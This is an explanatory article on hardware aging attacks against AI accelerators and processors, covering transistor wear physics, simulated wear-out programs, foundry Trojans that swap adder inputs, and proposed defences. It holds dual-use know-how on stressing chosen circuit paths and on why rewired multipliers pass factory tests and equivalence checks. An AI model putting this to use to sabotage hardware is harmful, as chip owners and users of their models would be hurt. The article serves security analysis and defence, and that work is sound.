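# Defences against hardware aging attacks on AI accelerators

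## How transistors age and why that matters to AI chips

A hardware aging attack deliberately makes chosen transistors in a chip wear out faster than they would in ordinary use. Transistors slow down as they age, and a chip whose transistors have slowed too far begins to make arithmetic errors. AI accelerators, the chips that carry out the arithmetic of neural networks, are exposed to this because they repeat the same operations, multiplying and adding, trillions of times a second in thousands of identical circuits. A wrong result seldom stops the machine and instead goes into the next calculation. Engineers have studied ordinary aging for decades and have many remedies, including extra time in each clock cycle, on-chip sensors and spare circuits. In *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores*, Mashburn, Knechtel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the established remedies and found none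 that accounted for deliberate wear.

### What wears out

Digital chips are built from switches called field-effect transistors. In each transistor, the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow through a channel between two others, the source and the drain. A very thin insulating layer, the gate oxide, separates the gate from the channel. Chips combine NMOS transistors, which conduct when the gate is at a high voltage (a logical 1), with PMOS transistors, which conduct when it is at a low voltage (a logical 0). A transistor's threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which it turns on. This is negative for a PMOS transistor, so "a higher threshold" below means one with a larger magnitude, which takes a larger swing in gate voltage to reach.

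The main cause of a rising threshold is bias temperature instability (BTI), which comes from a steady voltage on the gate. In a PMOS transistor, it is called negative BTI, or NBTI. The transistor is under stress while its gate input is 0. Positive charge builds up in the oxide and at its boundary with the silicon, which raises the threshold. When the input returns to 1, the transistor enters a recovery phase and part of the shift disappears. The share of time a transistor spends under stress is its duty cycle. NMOS transistors undergo a corresponding effect, positive BTI, which the review *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes to electrons caught in existing oxide defects. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) omits positive BTI from its simulations as too small to matter, and nearly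 all the work on aging attacks is about PMOS transistors.

Hot carrier injection (HCI) happens while a transistor switches. A strong electric field speeds up the charge carriers in the channel, and a few gain enough energy to enter the gate oxide, where they get trapped or cause damage. The transistor does not recover from this. Sources disagree about which transistors HCI affects most. Babu and colleagues say NMOS, because holes, the carriers in PMOS transistors, enter the oxide less readily than electrons. Mashburn and colleagues say PMOS. Xie and colleagues simulated a 14-nanometre accelerator at a constant 0.9 volts. In their simulations, BTI raised the PMOS threshold by 54.9 millivolts and HCI raised it by 18.2 millivolts. The NMOS threshold rose by 46.1 millivolts, all from HCI.

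Heat and a higher supply voltage speed up both processes, but BTI damage builds up when a signal stays constant, while HCI damage comes from repeated toggling. An attacker trying to wear out a PMOS transistor through BTI therefore tries to keep its input at 0. High activity on a chip does not necessarily mean that its transistors are under unusual stress.

### From a slow transistor to a wrong product

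A transistor's on-current is roughly proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold voltage, and its delay is inversely proportional to that current. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026) use this relation in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* and put the threshold shift at about 50 millivolts after ten years. This shift slows a chip more if it runs at low voltage to save power. Suppose a new transistor has a threshold of 0.3 volts. With a 0.8-volt supply, the difference falls from 0.5 to 0.45 volts and the delay grows by 11%. With a 0.6-volt supply, it falls from 0.3 to 0.25 volts and the delay grows by 20%.

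A slower gate matters only if it makes a signal arrive too late for the clock. A signal passes through a chain of gates between two storage elements, called flip-flops, and must reach the second one a little before the next clock edge. The slowest chain is the critical path, and it limits the clock speed. If aging makes a path's delay longer than the clock period, the new value arrives too late and the second flip-flop captures the old one. This timing error does harm only when the two values differ, so a worn path can give right answers for long stretches and then fail on particular inputs.

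In an AI accelerator, the signal path of most interest runs through a multiply-accumulate (MAC) unit, the circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. In binary addition, as in addition on paper, each column may pass a carry to the column on its left, so the leftmost bits, which are worth the most, tend to settle last and are the ones a late signal corrupts. The product of two 8-bit numbers has 16 bits and can be at most 65,025, and an error in its top bit changes it by 32,768. In *Reliability-Aware Quantization for Anti-Aging NPUs*, Salamin, Zervakis and colleagues (2021) modelled a MAC unit with an 8-bit multiplier and a 22-bit adder. With a threshold shift of only 20 millivolts and no spare time in the clock cycle, they found that one of the top two bits of the product flipped in about one multiplication in a thousand, which was more than the image classifiers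 they tested could tolerate.

Errors also add up, because a neural network seldom uses a product by itself. One output of a convolutional layer, common in image recognition, can take thousands of MAC operations (*READ*, 2023). If one operation in a million fails, independently of the others, an output that needs 4,000 of them has about one chance in 250 of containing an error. Engineers call such an error silent data corruption because the hardware does not report it.

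Accelerators commonly arrange their MAC units in a systolic array, a grid of processing elements that multiplies two matrices. One matrix streams in along the rows and the other along the columns. At each step, an element multiplies the two numbers it receives, adds the product to a partial sum and passes data to its neighbours. Most data therefore travels only a short distance, and the array accesses memory less often. Salamin and colleagues considered a 64-by-64 array, based on Google's Edge TPU, with 4,096 MAC units. One worn unit can corrupt every sum it contributes to, and because all the units share a clock, slowing it to prevent these errors slows the whole array.

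### Guardbands

Designers' oldest answer to aging is to leave slack in the clock period. They estimate the critical path's delay at the end of the chip's planned life and set the clock period to match from the first day. The difference between the aged delay and the fresh one is the guardband. Karimi, Kanuparthi and colleagues (2015), in *MAGIC*, put it at 5% to 10% of a processor's rated frequency, and Mashburn and colleagues assume 10%. A clock period 10% longer means about 9% fewer operations per second, and this loss applies even in the early years, when the chip has hardly aged.

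Accelerators can lose more speed to the aging guardband. Salamin and colleagues calculated that a MAC unit would run 23% faster without one. This is roughly an upper bound, since they tuned the circuit for maximum speed and assumed that every transistor undergoes the full ten-year shift. Designers can also provide the margin as extra supply voltage, which doesn't slow the clock but uses more power throughout the chip's life. The added heat then speeds up aging.

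Either way, someone has to guess how hard users will stress the chip. The harm from a wrong guess depends on how the chip ages.

### The aging law

Mashburn and colleagues use a standard formula for long-term BTI. For a single gate, at a fixed temperature and voltage, it reads

added delay = A × tⁿ × (β / (1 − β))ⁿ

where t is time, β is the duty cycle, A is a constant that depends on the technology and the temperature, and n is about 1/6. For a whole path, one adds up the contributions of its gates.

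The small exponent makes aging fast at first and slow afterwards. A path that will gain 10% in delay over five years gains about half of that in the first month. The duty cycle has a modest effect over most of its range, and going from 50% to 90% multiplies the added delay by 1.44. As the duty cycle approaches 100%, the last term rises steeply and without limit, so the formula cannot describe a transistor under constant stress.

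Lifetime here means the time until the added delay has used up the guardband. Because the added delay grows with the sixth root of time, lifetime falls with the sixth power of the rate of wear. Mashburn and colleagues report an attack that shortens the life of its target path 7.1-fold. By the sixth-root law, that attack raised the added delay at any given moment by a factor of 7.1^(1/6), or about 1.39. If a 10% guardband would have lasted five years of normal use, the path under attack would use it up in a little over eight months. After five years its added delay would be 13.9%, so a guardband of about 13.9% would restore the planned life.

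In a separate check in the same paper, Mashburn and colleagues used gate delays characterised for two years of aging and found the attacked path 13.0% slower. The worked example above would give a similar figure, 11.9%, at that age.

So an attacker can take away most of a chip's life with only a moderate increase in stress. Defenders also gain a lot from small changes. A measure that cuts the added delay by a tenth lengthens life by a factor of 1.9, and moving the guardband from 10% to 13.9% lowers clock speed by only about 3.4%. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the designers knew how strong the attack would be and which path it would hit. A defence reported to "triple lifetime" may have reduced the added delay by only 17%. Small changes have less effect on lifetime under HCI. Babu and colleagues give exponents of 0.3 to 0.7, and at 0.5 lifetime changes only with the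 square of the rate of wear.

Physicists have long disagreed about what BTI is, so it is reasonable to ask how far the law can be trusted. In the reaction-diffusion model, stress breaks bonds between silicon and hydrogen at the edge of the oxide, and the hydrogen diffuses away. Some of it returns during recovery and repairs the bonds. The exponent of 1/6 comes from this model, assuming the hydrogen diffuses as H₂ molecules. In the rival charge-trapping model, defects in the oxide capture holes from the channel and release them microseconds to many hours later.

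Grasser, Kaczer and colleagues (2011), in *The Paradigm Shift in Understanding the Bias Temperature Instability*, argued for trapping, largely based on how transistors recover after stress. After 10,000 seconds of stress, the reaction-diffusion model predicts that 1% of the shift will disappear in the first second of recovery. In measurements, recovery is well under way within microseconds and continues roughly evenly on a logarithmic time scale. Very small transistors recover in separate steps, each the release of a single hole, which is hard to explain by diffusion. Stathis (2018), in *The physics of NBTI*, still saw no consensus on the mechanism. Guo, Huang and Chen (2026), in *RASP*, describe the defect-based picture as now widely accepted, though they credit reaction-diffusion with explaining the power law in time.

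The time exponent is fairly well settled despite this dispute. Babu and colleagues cite 0.17, which measurements support. The effect of the duty cycle is much less certain. For a transistor under stress half the time, reaction-diffusion predicts about 80% of the shift that constant stress would cause, whereas Grasser and colleagues report measured values typically below 50%, with a sharp jump as the duty cycle nears 100%. If they are right, an input that never switches does far more harm than one that switches occasionally, and even short breaks from stress are valuable. The uncertainty also makes every calculated lifetime rather imprecise. A 10% error in the duty-cycle term causes an error of about 77% in lifetime, so a figure such as 7.1 is best read as "several-fold".

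### Three sources of aging

Incidental aging happens without an attacker. It depends on the temperature and on whatever data happens to pass through the chip, and the busiest parts do not always age the most. *Use It or Lose It*, a study of the networks that connect processor cores, found that the routers with the least traffic limited the network's life, because their signals stayed constant and NBTI continued without interruption. Arithmetic circuits in steady use age more slowly. When Xie and colleagues traced a neural network running on a systolic array, most gates on a typical critical path had duty cycles between 0.4 and 0.6. By the law, a path with all its gates at 0.4 would last 2.25 times as long as one with all at 0.6, a spread that a designer can plan for.

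Software can age a circuit by feeding it inputs chosen to keep particular transistors under stress. Researchers have published programs that do this to general-purpose processors. The one by Mashburn and colleagues needs only ordinary user access, but whoever writes it must know the circuit in detail. They suggest that a similar program could disable the neural processor in a self-driving car, but they ran their experiments on a processor's floating-point unit, so the threat to accelerators from such programs is still an extrapolation. The program has to occupy the hardware for months, which gives a defender time to notice or interrupt it. Once it stops, some of the BTI shift recovers.

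A dishonest foundry, or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, can alter a chip's design before it is made so that normal work wears the chip out. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) shows that swapping the input wires of some adders is enough. The sums stay correct, but different PMOS transistors receive the zeros that stress them. A new chip with this change gives the right answers on time, so it can pass the usual factory tests, but in the paper's simulations it later failed despite a fixed guardband. The owner's own neural networks supply the stress, so there is no malicious program to find or stop. Pausing the work lets the transistors partly recover, but the altered wiring stresses them again when the work resumes.

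## Programs that wear out a processor, and forced recovery as a defence

An attacker who relies on software alone cannot alter the chip and can use only the instructions available to any programmer. Two research groups have simulated such attacks on general-purpose processors and proposed defences, most of which force the stressed transistors to rest.

### Two simulated attacks

Karimi and colleagues published the first attack in 2015 and called it MAGIC, for "malicious aging in circuits/cores". They considered several possible attackers. A phone owner with a scratched screen might wear out the handset to get a replacement under warranty. A manufacturer might slow down old models to sell new ones. A foreign supplier of radars or satellites might hide the attack program in the equipment and start it remotely.

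The attack program targets the execute stage of the OpenSPARC T1, a processor whose design is public. This stage does the arithmetic and contains the chip's critical path, a chain of 110 gates. The program puts the circuit into a particular internal state, then repeats ordinary arithmetic instructions that keep the path's PMOS transistors under stress. In simulation at 80 °C, the path was 10.92% slower after one month, 13.25% after two and 16.8% after six, so the slowdown exceeded a 10% guardband within the first month. At 100 °C, the path was 12.9% slower after one month.

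For comparison, ten pairs of randomly chosen instructions, run in the same way, caused an average slowdown of 0.28% after one month and 0.41% after six. The attack therefore did 39 times as much damage after one month, but this ratio is hard to believe. Extending the random result by the sixth-root law gives a slowdown of about 0.6% after five years, far below the usual guardband of 5% to 10%. Either chip makers use a guardband that is almost entirely unnecessary, or random instructions don't represent ordinary use well.

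Mashburn and colleagues, who published the Targeted Wearout Attack in August 2025, used a better baseline. They measured the attack's 7.1-fold reduction in lifetime against a standard set of scientific programs. One of these programs aged the path at a fifth of the average rate because it seldom used the circuit, while another aged it at 3.39 times the average rate. The attack would use up a five-year guardband in about eight months. By the same arithmetic, the second program would use it up in about a year and a half if it ran all the time. The attack is therefore only about twice as fast as the most damaging of the ordinary programs.

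The two attacks also have different aims, since MAGIC makes a processor fail, while the later attack leaves it running and corrupts the results of other people's programs. Mashburn and colleagues chose a path of 25 gates in the floating-point unit of BOOM, an open processor design that uses the RISC-V instruction set. The path is part of the fused multiply-add circuit, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, much like a MAC unit in an AI accelerator.

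In one simulated calculation, the worn path left an old 1 among the leading bits of an intermediate result. The processor counts the zeros before the first 1 to work out the exponent, and this count was 26 too low, so the answer was roughly 2²⁶, or 67 million, times too large. In another example, a unit that had aged more evenly got half of the digits and the sign wrong as well. Mashburn and colleagues therefore call the targeted version more discreet. Its error is still conspicuous in this case, but they note that an attacker could pick a different path to cause subtler errors.

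Both groups calculated the wear rather than wearing out real chips. They used reaction-diffusion models, so the doubts about the effect of the duty cycle apply to all of these figures.

### What the attacker must know and control

Both attacks require the circuit's netlist, the complete list of its gates and their connections. Karimi and colleagues assume that an insider leaks it or that an expert recovers it from a finished chip. One expert is enough, since anyone can run the program afterwards. Mashburn and colleagues add that open-source designs make the netlist easy, "even trivial", to get. That seems too strong, because published source code describes what a circuit does, and each manufacturer's software turns it into a different netlist. Mashburn and colleagues generated their own netlist for the experiment, and they expect a real attacker to work from a reverse-engineered one.

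Small differences between chips mean that the slowest path on a given chip may not be the slowest in the design, so an attacker may target the wrong one. This offers only limited protection. Karimi and colleagues found that the ten slowest paths in the execute stage had delays within 2% of one another. Under attack, the slowest path's delay rose by 10% in under a month and the tenth-slowest path's in two months, so a wrong guess sets the attacker back by about a month.

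The two attackers need very different control over the machine. MAGIC has to set 77 flip-flops to stress the whole path. If it controls only 20 of them, the slowdown after six months falls to 1.57%, but with 60 it is still 9.95%, so a defence that disturbed only a few flip-flops would achieve little. The operating system disturbs all of them whenever it pauses one program to run another. Karimi and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls the operating system and can turn these interruptions off, which in practice means the attacker is the device's owner or maker.

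The attacker in the 2025 paper has only an ordinary user account. Mashburn and colleagues imagine a cloud customer who arranges to share a server with the victim, or a web page whose script wears out the visitor's processor. They tested neither case, and the second would require the visitor to keep the page open for months. In both cases, the victim's program must run on the worn core at some point.

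A program that occupies a processor for weeks is easy to notice, as Karimi and colleagues concede. In their scenarios, the program goes unnoticed only because the person who would notice it is the attacker. A cloud provider would find such an attack harder to detect, because a customer who keeps a processor busy for months looks like any other heavy user. Power readings would not help much, because the strongest attack patterns in the 2025 study drew about as much power as the ordinary scientific programs.

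### Why it does not help to wait for idle time

Many remedies for ordinary aging use a circuit's idle time. Penelope, a processor design that Abella, Vera and González proposed in 2007, feeds recovery inputs to idle circuits. Karimi and colleagues dismissed it because their attack program runs continuously and the critical path is never idle. This is not quite true of the later attack, which gave the floating-point unit no new instruction in 14% of cycles.

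Those idle cycles would not protect the processor. Mashburn and colleagues calculated the wear by subtracting the idle cycles from the time under stress, as though the transistors rested in every one of them. Penelope could do no better than that, so an attacker could expect roughly the same 7.1-fold loss of life on a processor that already had it.

A related scheme uses "no-operation" instructions (NOPs), which do nothing and fill the time while a processor waits for data or for the outcome of a branch. In *NBTI Mitigation by Optimized NOP Assignment and Insertion*, Firouzi, Kiamehr and Tahoori gave these instructions operands that let as many critical transistors as possible recover. The choice of operands mattered much more than the choice of instruction. In simulations of ordinary programs on a simple processor, the scheme lengthened the processor's life by 37% on average and added less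 than 1% to its area and power.

By the sixth-root law, a 37% longer life means about 5% less added delay, which is small compared with the 39% that the Targeted Wearout Attack adds. An attacker would prevent even that reduction. Mashburn and colleagues wrote their program so that it seldom waits for memory or for earlier results, which leaves little need for the scheme's restful filler instructions. In the software version, the compiler inserts these instructions, so attackers who compile their own programs can leave them out.

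Tiwari and Torrellas's *Facelift* limits the slowdown from aging without needing idle time. Manufacturing differences make some cores on a chip faster than others, and where all cores share a clock, the slowest one sets its speed. The scheduler measures how hot each job runs and sends hot jobs to the fast cores, which can slow down somewhat before they limit the chip. The slowest core stays cool and ages least. On one simulated 16-core chip, this reduced the slowdown after seven years from about 23% to 14%. Combined with small, well-timed changes in voltage, it allowed a clock speed 14% to 15% higher on average.

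Karimi and colleagues object that a malicious program wears out whichever core the scheduler places it on. The problem may be worse, because Facelift sorts jobs by temperature, and a program that ages transistors by holding signals constant need not run hot. If the scheduler classified it as a cool job, it would send the program to the slowest core, which has the least margin.

However, about once a month, Facelift runs test programs on each core at increasing clock speeds to find the fastest cores. This would expose a core that had slowed much more than its neighbours, provided that the test programs happened to use the worn path.

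### Moving programs and healing instructions

Karimi and colleagues proposed two defences that act whether or not the processor is busy. The first periodically moves every running program, or thread, to another core. The move destroys the internal state that MAGIC depends on, so they expect the instructions that follow to do no further harm. In their test, swapping all threads between two cores every 2 billion instructions slowed standard benchmarks by 0.14% on average, even on the pessimistic assumption that the cores transferred their entire cache contents each time.

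The second defence uses "healing instructions". A counter in the processor counts the instructions issued. After 2 billion, the processor pauses the program for 1,000 cycles and runs a stored sequence that puts a 1 on the inputs of the gates along the critical path, so that their PMOS transistors recover. The sequence must leave the paused program's data unchanged. The average slowdown was 0.18%.

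Karimi and colleagues report only those two slowdowns. They did not simulate the attack with either defence in place, so they have no figure for the aging prevented, and a rough estimate is discouraging.

If the processor completes about one instruction per cycle, the healing pause takes up one part in two million of its time. That should cost 0.00005% in speed, not 0.18%, and Karimi and colleagues do not explain the difference. For the benefit, Tiwari and Torrellas give a formula based on the reaction-diffusion model:

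remaining shift = shift under stress × (1 − √(0.35 × r))

where r is the share of the total time spent in recovery. With r at one in two million, the transistors regain 0.04% of their threshold shift. By the sixth-root law, MAGIC uses up a 10% guardband in about 18 days, and the pauses would delay this by about an hour. If the pauses really took 0.18% of the time, the transistors would regain 2.5% and the delay would be three days.

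The charge-trapping model is hardly more favourable. A thousand cycles at one gigahertz last a microsecond, which is long enough for some defects to release their charge, but the fastest ones probably fill again soon after the program resumes. Part of the shift is permanent, and the recoverable part, according to *Universality of BTI recovery*, disappears at a rate that depends on the ratio of the recovery time to the stress time before it. That ratio is tiny for a microsecond of recovery after even one second of stress.

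An effective defence would need thousands of times as much recovery time as the pause that Karimi and colleagues tested. To bring the Targeted Wearout Attack down to the wear of ordinary programs, it must remove 28% of the added delay. By the formula above, the circuit would have to spend more than a fifth of its time in recovery. The duty-cycle law that Mashburn and colleagues use gives nearly half, if the attack keeps every gate under stress for the 86% of cycles in which the unit is busy.

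Neither defence prevents the attack from starting again. Karimi and colleagues rejected a simpler idea, clearing the processor's pipeline from time to time, because the attacker can repeat the whole program in a loop to restore the internal state. The same loop would restore that state after a healing pause or a move to another core. It should also do so after the operating system interrupts the program, in which case the attacker may not need control of the operating system after all.

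Moving the program then spreads the damage over more cores. Suppose it alternates between two, so each is under attack half of the time. If the resulting shift is 80% of what constant stress would cause, as the reaction-diffusion model predicts, the sixth-root law implies that each core would last 3.8 times as long, or a little over two months, after which both would fail. If the shift is 50%, which is closer to the measurements, each core would last 64 times as long, or about three years.

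MAGIC's own figures grow at closer to the fourth root of time, which would reduce the two factors to 2.4 and 16. Moving programs between cores could still be a useful defence if the measurements are right and the attacker is running only one program. An attacker who ran a copy on every core would cancel the benefit.

Another weakness, which Karimi and colleagues acknowledge, is that healing instructions relieve only the critical path, so an attacker can target another path that is nearly as slow. A processor has too many paths to monitor them all, so the researchers suggest combining healing instructions with moving the threads, in the hope that this will protect the paths that the instructions miss.

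It is also unclear who would install these defences, because in two of the three MAGIC scenarios the attacker is the company that makes the device. In the third, the attacker controls the operating system, so the hardware would have to move the threads. The defences make more sense against the user-level attacker of 2025, whom Karimi and colleagues did not consider.

### Exercise vectors, monitors and counters

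Mashburn and colleagues outlined several defences but tested none. The first is a larger and more flexible version of healing instructions. The processor would store sets of inputs, called exercise vectors, in read-only memory and feed them to an arithmetic unit between periods of heavy use. These vectors are meant to relieve the PMOS transistors without putting too much stress on the NMOS transistors.

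It is hard to decide how often to run the vectors. Running them too seldom lets the attack succeed, but running them too often uses power and makes the circuit switch more, which speeds up hot carrier injection. Mashburn and colleagues therefore suggest on-chip monitors that start the vectors when a path needs them. Since real protection might take a fifth or more of the unit's time, it makes sense to run the vectors only during an attack. Much of the slowdown would then fall on the attacker's own program, because it is the one occupying the unit.

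Monitors take up area and power, however, and designers usually fit them only to the most critical paths. An attacker who has the netlist can choose a path without one. The same attack method should also work on other parts of the processor, and each would need its own monitors and vectors. Mashburn and colleagues warn that the total overhead could rise quickly.

Mashburn and colleagues also suggest recognising the program by its behaviour. The attack code loads a few operands and then computes results that nothing reads. Counters in the processor could track these unused results and start a countermeasure when they pass a threshold. The researchers expect a skilled programmer to find a way round this. They compare the problem to Rowhammer, which engineers are still trying to stop. In that attack, rapid access to one row of a memory chip changes bits in neighbouring rows.

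Karimi and colleagues had already considered a cruder rule: stopping any program that repeats one instruction too many times. They rejected it because it would also stop some legitimate programs and does not suit processors that apply a single instruction to many pieces of data. AI accelerators are an extreme case of such processors. A systolic array does little except multiply and add, so the rule would stop all of its normal work.

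Counting unused results might not work on an accelerator either, because an attacker could run what looks like a real neural network, with chosen weights, and save every output. The time that individual operand bits stay constant would be a more direct measure of the stress, but the threshold would have to allow for the many zeros in ordinary neural networks.

No one seems to have published a test of any of these proposals since August 2025, on a processor core or on an accelerator.

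### Neural processors and shared accelerators

It is uncertain how well such a program would work on a neural processor. A single stream of inputs to a systolic array reaches many MAC units and could wear out the same path in all of them. But most users submit a model to a compiler, which decides where and when each multiplication takes place, so they have less control over a particular gate than someone who writes instructions for a processor core.

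The duty-cycle law gives a rough estimate of the possible damage. If an attacker could raise the duty cycle of every gate on a path from 0.5, the middle of the range that Xie and colleagues found in normal work, to 0.86, the path would last about one-sixth as long. That is close to the result for the floating-point unit, but no one appears to have shown that inputs to a neural network can keep so many gates under stress at once.

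A chip that changes its voltage to save power could fail earlier. Sarmadi and colleagues describe "short-term aging", in which a chip ages at a high voltage, switches to a lower one and can make timing errors within hours. They simulated normal aging, not an attack, but their results suggest that a guardband measured only at full voltage may be too small for an accelerator that often runs at lower voltages.

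The best evidence from real shared hardware comes from FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rearrange by loading a configuration file. Cloud companies rent them out, usually to one customer at a time, to speed up neural networks and other heavy computation. In *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) experimented on FPGAs in Amazon's F1 service. When a design held a wire at the same value for some hours, the transistors along it aged slightly. The provider erases the configuration before renting the chip to someone else, but erasing it does not reverse the wear. The next customer could load a timing sensor and work out from small changes in delay whether the wire had carried a 0 or a 1.

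Drewes and colleagues studied the theft of secrets, such as cryptographic keys and neural network weights, and they informed Amazon in July 2022. Their work did not involve timing errors, and the delays they measured provide little evidence about whether a customer could wear out a chip. But it shows that an ordinary customer can age chosen wires in a rented accelerator and that the effect outlasts the rental. Causing errors would be simpler than stealing secrets in one respect, because a worn chip would affect whoever rented it next, whereas a thief has to obtain the same chip that the victim has just given up. The attacker would still need to know which wires later customers were likely to use. Some of this information is public because suppliers distribute ready-made FPGA designs for neural networks.

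The sensor in the same experiment used only circuits that any customer can load and needed no special access, so a provider could run a similar one between rentals and withdraw chips that had slowed unusually. The provider could also let a chip rest, or load it with values that reverse the stress, while the attacker has no program on it. Either would cost rental income, and short rests would achieve little. An hour of recovery after a month of constant stress removes about 2% of the threshold shift, a day about 11% and a week about 26%, according to Tiwari and Torrellas's formula.

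## Rewired adders in AI chips, and tests that could expose them

The attack that Heidary and Joardar published in March 2026 needs no malicious program, because the altered chip wears out in normal use. It extends their *Aging Attack on Systolic Array-based AI accelerators via NBTI-Induced Aging*, which they presented at the ISQED conference in 2025. They imagine a company that designs an accelerator and tests the finished chips itself, but uses an outside foundry or buys ready-made circuit blocks. The foundry or supplier wants to make the customers' models less accurate or damage the company's reputation.

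### What the swap does

A multiplier consists largely of full adders, small circuits that add three bits and produce a sum bit and a carry bit. Each of an adder's three inputs connects to different transistors, and some wires inside a multiplier are 0 more often than others. For example, a wire carrying the product of one bit from each operand is 0 three-quarters of the time when the operands are random, because the product is 1 only if both bits are 1. Connecting such a wire to a different input of the adder moves the stress to different transistors without changing the sum.

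Heidary and Joardar applied every possible pair of operands to an array multiplier and counted how often each PMOS transistor was under stress. In the original circuit, most transistors had similar duty cycles. After the swaps, the duty cycles spread towards both extremes. Some transistors then age less than before, but the whole path still slows down because others age more.

### Simulated damage

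Heidary and Joardar simulated altered multipliers but did not build a chip. They used a 22-nanometre GlobalFoundries process with a 0.8-volt supply and a PMOS threshold of 0.45 volts, and modelled only NBTI. They compared array multipliers, which add partial results row by row, with Wallace trees, which add many of them in parallel. The table shows how much delay the attack added beyond natural aging after four years in 8-bit multipliers, by the number of altered adders on the critical path.

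| Adders altered on the critical path | Array multiplier | Wallace tree |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 19% | 39% |
| 75% | 25% | 45% |
| 100% | 29% | 48% |

The attack slowed larger multipliers more. With a tenth of all adders altered, delay rose over four years by 9% in a 6-bit array multiplier and 20% in a 16-bit one. Differences between transistors and between workloads weakened the attack only a little. Altering the critical path of an 8-bit array multiplier increased its longest delay after one year by 16% under uniform conditions, and by 13% in 50,000 trials with random starting thresholds and random shares of zeros in the data.

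The size of these delays is open to doubt. Under the sixth-root law, the added delay should grow 1.26-fold from one year to four, but the attack's extra delay in the array multiplier grew 1.8-fold, from 16% to 29%. In the conference version, the total slowdown grew from 11% after a month to 72% after four years. Delay rises more than proportionally when the threshold shift is large, which explains part of the difference. However, a 72% slowdown at these voltages would require a shift of nearly 150 millivolts in every transistor on the path. Sarmadi and colleagues put the shift after ten years at about 50 millivolts, though for a different process. It seems safe to conclude that swapped inputs speed up aging, but the effect could be well below these figures.

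To estimate errors, Heidary and Joardar assumed a fixed guardband equal to the worst natural aging over four years. They counted a multiplication as wrong if the altered circuit took longer than the guardband allowed. With every path altered, 16% of operand pairs gave wrong results after four years in an 8-bit array multiplier, and 35% did in a 16-bit one. With only the critical path altered, the 8-bit figure was 3%. Most operand pairs don't use the slowest path, so altering the other paths makes many more results late even though it hardly changes the longest delay.

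Four years is a short design life. If added delay grows as any fixed power of time, the time until the first errors is proportional to the lifetime that the guardband allows for, so with a ten-year guardband the first errors would take 2.5 times as long to appear.

### Effect on neural networks

Accuracy stayed roughly constant in the first years, then fell once the added delay exceeded the guardband. Heidary and Joardar report that after four years, with 8-bit multipliers and every path altered, convolutional networks for image recognition lost 51 percentage points on average, a graph neural network that classified chemical compounds lost 26, and the language model BERT, a transformer, lost 14. The average over all models and datasets was 38 points, pulled up by the convolutional networks, which made up most of the tests. The often-quoted figure of 64 points is the largest single loss. The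 earlier conference version reported an average of 66 points, but the later study covers more kinds of model and is the better guide.

These numbers don't show that transformers resist the attack. BERT had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, and guessing gets half of those right. Its accuracy could therefore fall by at most 50 points, while an image classifier with ten classes could lose 90. Heidary and Joardar expect larger losses on harder language tasks, but they did not test a large generative model.

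An attacker does not need to alter much of the circuit. Darknet, one of the image networks, lost 40 points when only the critical path was altered, 53 with three paths and 55 with all of them. The errors were also fairly mild. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. The swaps affected only the multiplication of the mantissas, so the wrong products kept their sign and exponent. In the attack on a processor core, by comparison, the result was 67 million times too large.

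### Earlier aging Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. Trojans that work by wearing out a chip have been studied since at least 2009, when Shiyanovskii, Wolff and colleagues described in *Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans* how an engineer at a foundry could adjust the manufacturing process so that chips work normally at first and fail within months or a few years. *Hardware Trojan by Hot Carrier Injection* (2009) covers a version based on switching damage. Both papers concluded that no technique could detect every variant. In *Workload-Aware Lifetime Trojan based on Statistical Aging Manipulation* (2017), Tseng, Wang and colleagues added small circuits that change the duty cycle of chosen signals, and could usually set a chip's lifetime to within 10% of a target.

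Heidary and Joardar simulated two earlier types of attack for comparison. After four years, the added duty-cycle circuits caused errors in 7% of multiplications and the altered manufacturing process in 2%, compared with 16% for a fully rewired multiplier. The comparison is unfair to the altered process because the simulation gave the transistors a threshold voltage 10% higher from the first day, whereas Shiyanovskii and colleagues had in mind chips that begin at normal speed and then age faster. The higher starting threshold would slow a new PMOS transistor by about 15%, which might show up in a factory test.

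A gradual loss of accuracy can also have causes other than aging. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* (Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues, 2026) presents other malicious hardware changes that degrade a model little by little, and uses a sensitivity analysis to find the weights where interference does the most harm. An owner who sees accuracy fall would still have to find the cause.

### Why a new chip passes its tests

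Factories test chips with input patterns that reveal known kinds of manufacturing defect, such as a wire stuck at 0, and check that the chip gives the right answers. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (Surabhi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual reasons why such tests miss Trojans. The Trojan may not behave like any known defect, it may respond only to a rare input, and a 64-bit circuit has too many possible inputs to test them all.

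Rewired adders would pass factory tests even if the tests covered every input. An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 possible operand pairs, and one with rewired adders multiplies them all correctly when new. It does so even at full clock speed, because aging has not yet used up its guardband.

Formal equivalence checking fails for a similar reason. This method uses software to prove that two circuit descriptions give the same output for every input. The original and rewired multipliers do, so the software correctly reports them as equivalent. They differ only in how they age, which the proof does not cover.

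Other tests look for electrical signs of extra gates, such as leakage current or unusual power use, but the rewired multiplier has no extra gates. *On the Effect of Aging in Detecting Hardware Trojan Horses with Template Analysis* (Karimi, Danger and Guilley, 2018) compared the power traces of a small encryption circuit containing a Trojan with those of a genuine copy. The Trojan replaced a single gate with another type. In simulation, detecting it took 195 traces in a new device and 137 in a device aged for 20 weeks. Swapping two inputs may well change power use less than replacing a gate does, although aging could make the swap easier to detect too.

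### Comparing the wiring with the design

The most direct check is to take a chip apart. An engineer removes its layers one by one, photographs each, reconstructs the netlist and compares it with the original. The comparison has to cover every input pin of every adder, because a comparison of function alone would miss swapped inputs.

Taking a chip apart to check its wiring is slow and expensive, and it destroys the chip. Both Surabhi and colleagues and Karimi, Danger and Guilley also object that it proves nothing about the chips left intact. That objection is weaker for rewired adders, because a foundry prints the wiring of every chip in a batch from the same masks, so a swap in the masks appears in every chip. Taking apart a few would expose it, unless the foundry used a second, altered set of masks for part of the order.

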